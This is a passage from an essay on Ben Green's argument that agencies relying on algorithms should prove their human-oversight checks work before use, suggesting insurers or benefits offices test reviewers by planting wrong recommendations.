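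Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before use begins. A defender of oversight could reply that even a weak check protects some people, and that requiring proof first might delay useful systems or leave people with no check in the meantime. That reply is persuasive if the system will operate anyway, but not if the agency was allowed to use it because it promised a human check. In that case, a check with a 14% catch rate would have secured permission for a system the public might otherwise have refused.

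Green wrote about governments, but his demand for evidence could apply to any employer that cites human approval as a safeguard. Before relying on its reviewers, an insurer or a benefits office could plant 100 wrong recommendations among real ones and publish how many the reviewers rejected. A developer who risks only their own files does not need a public hearing.
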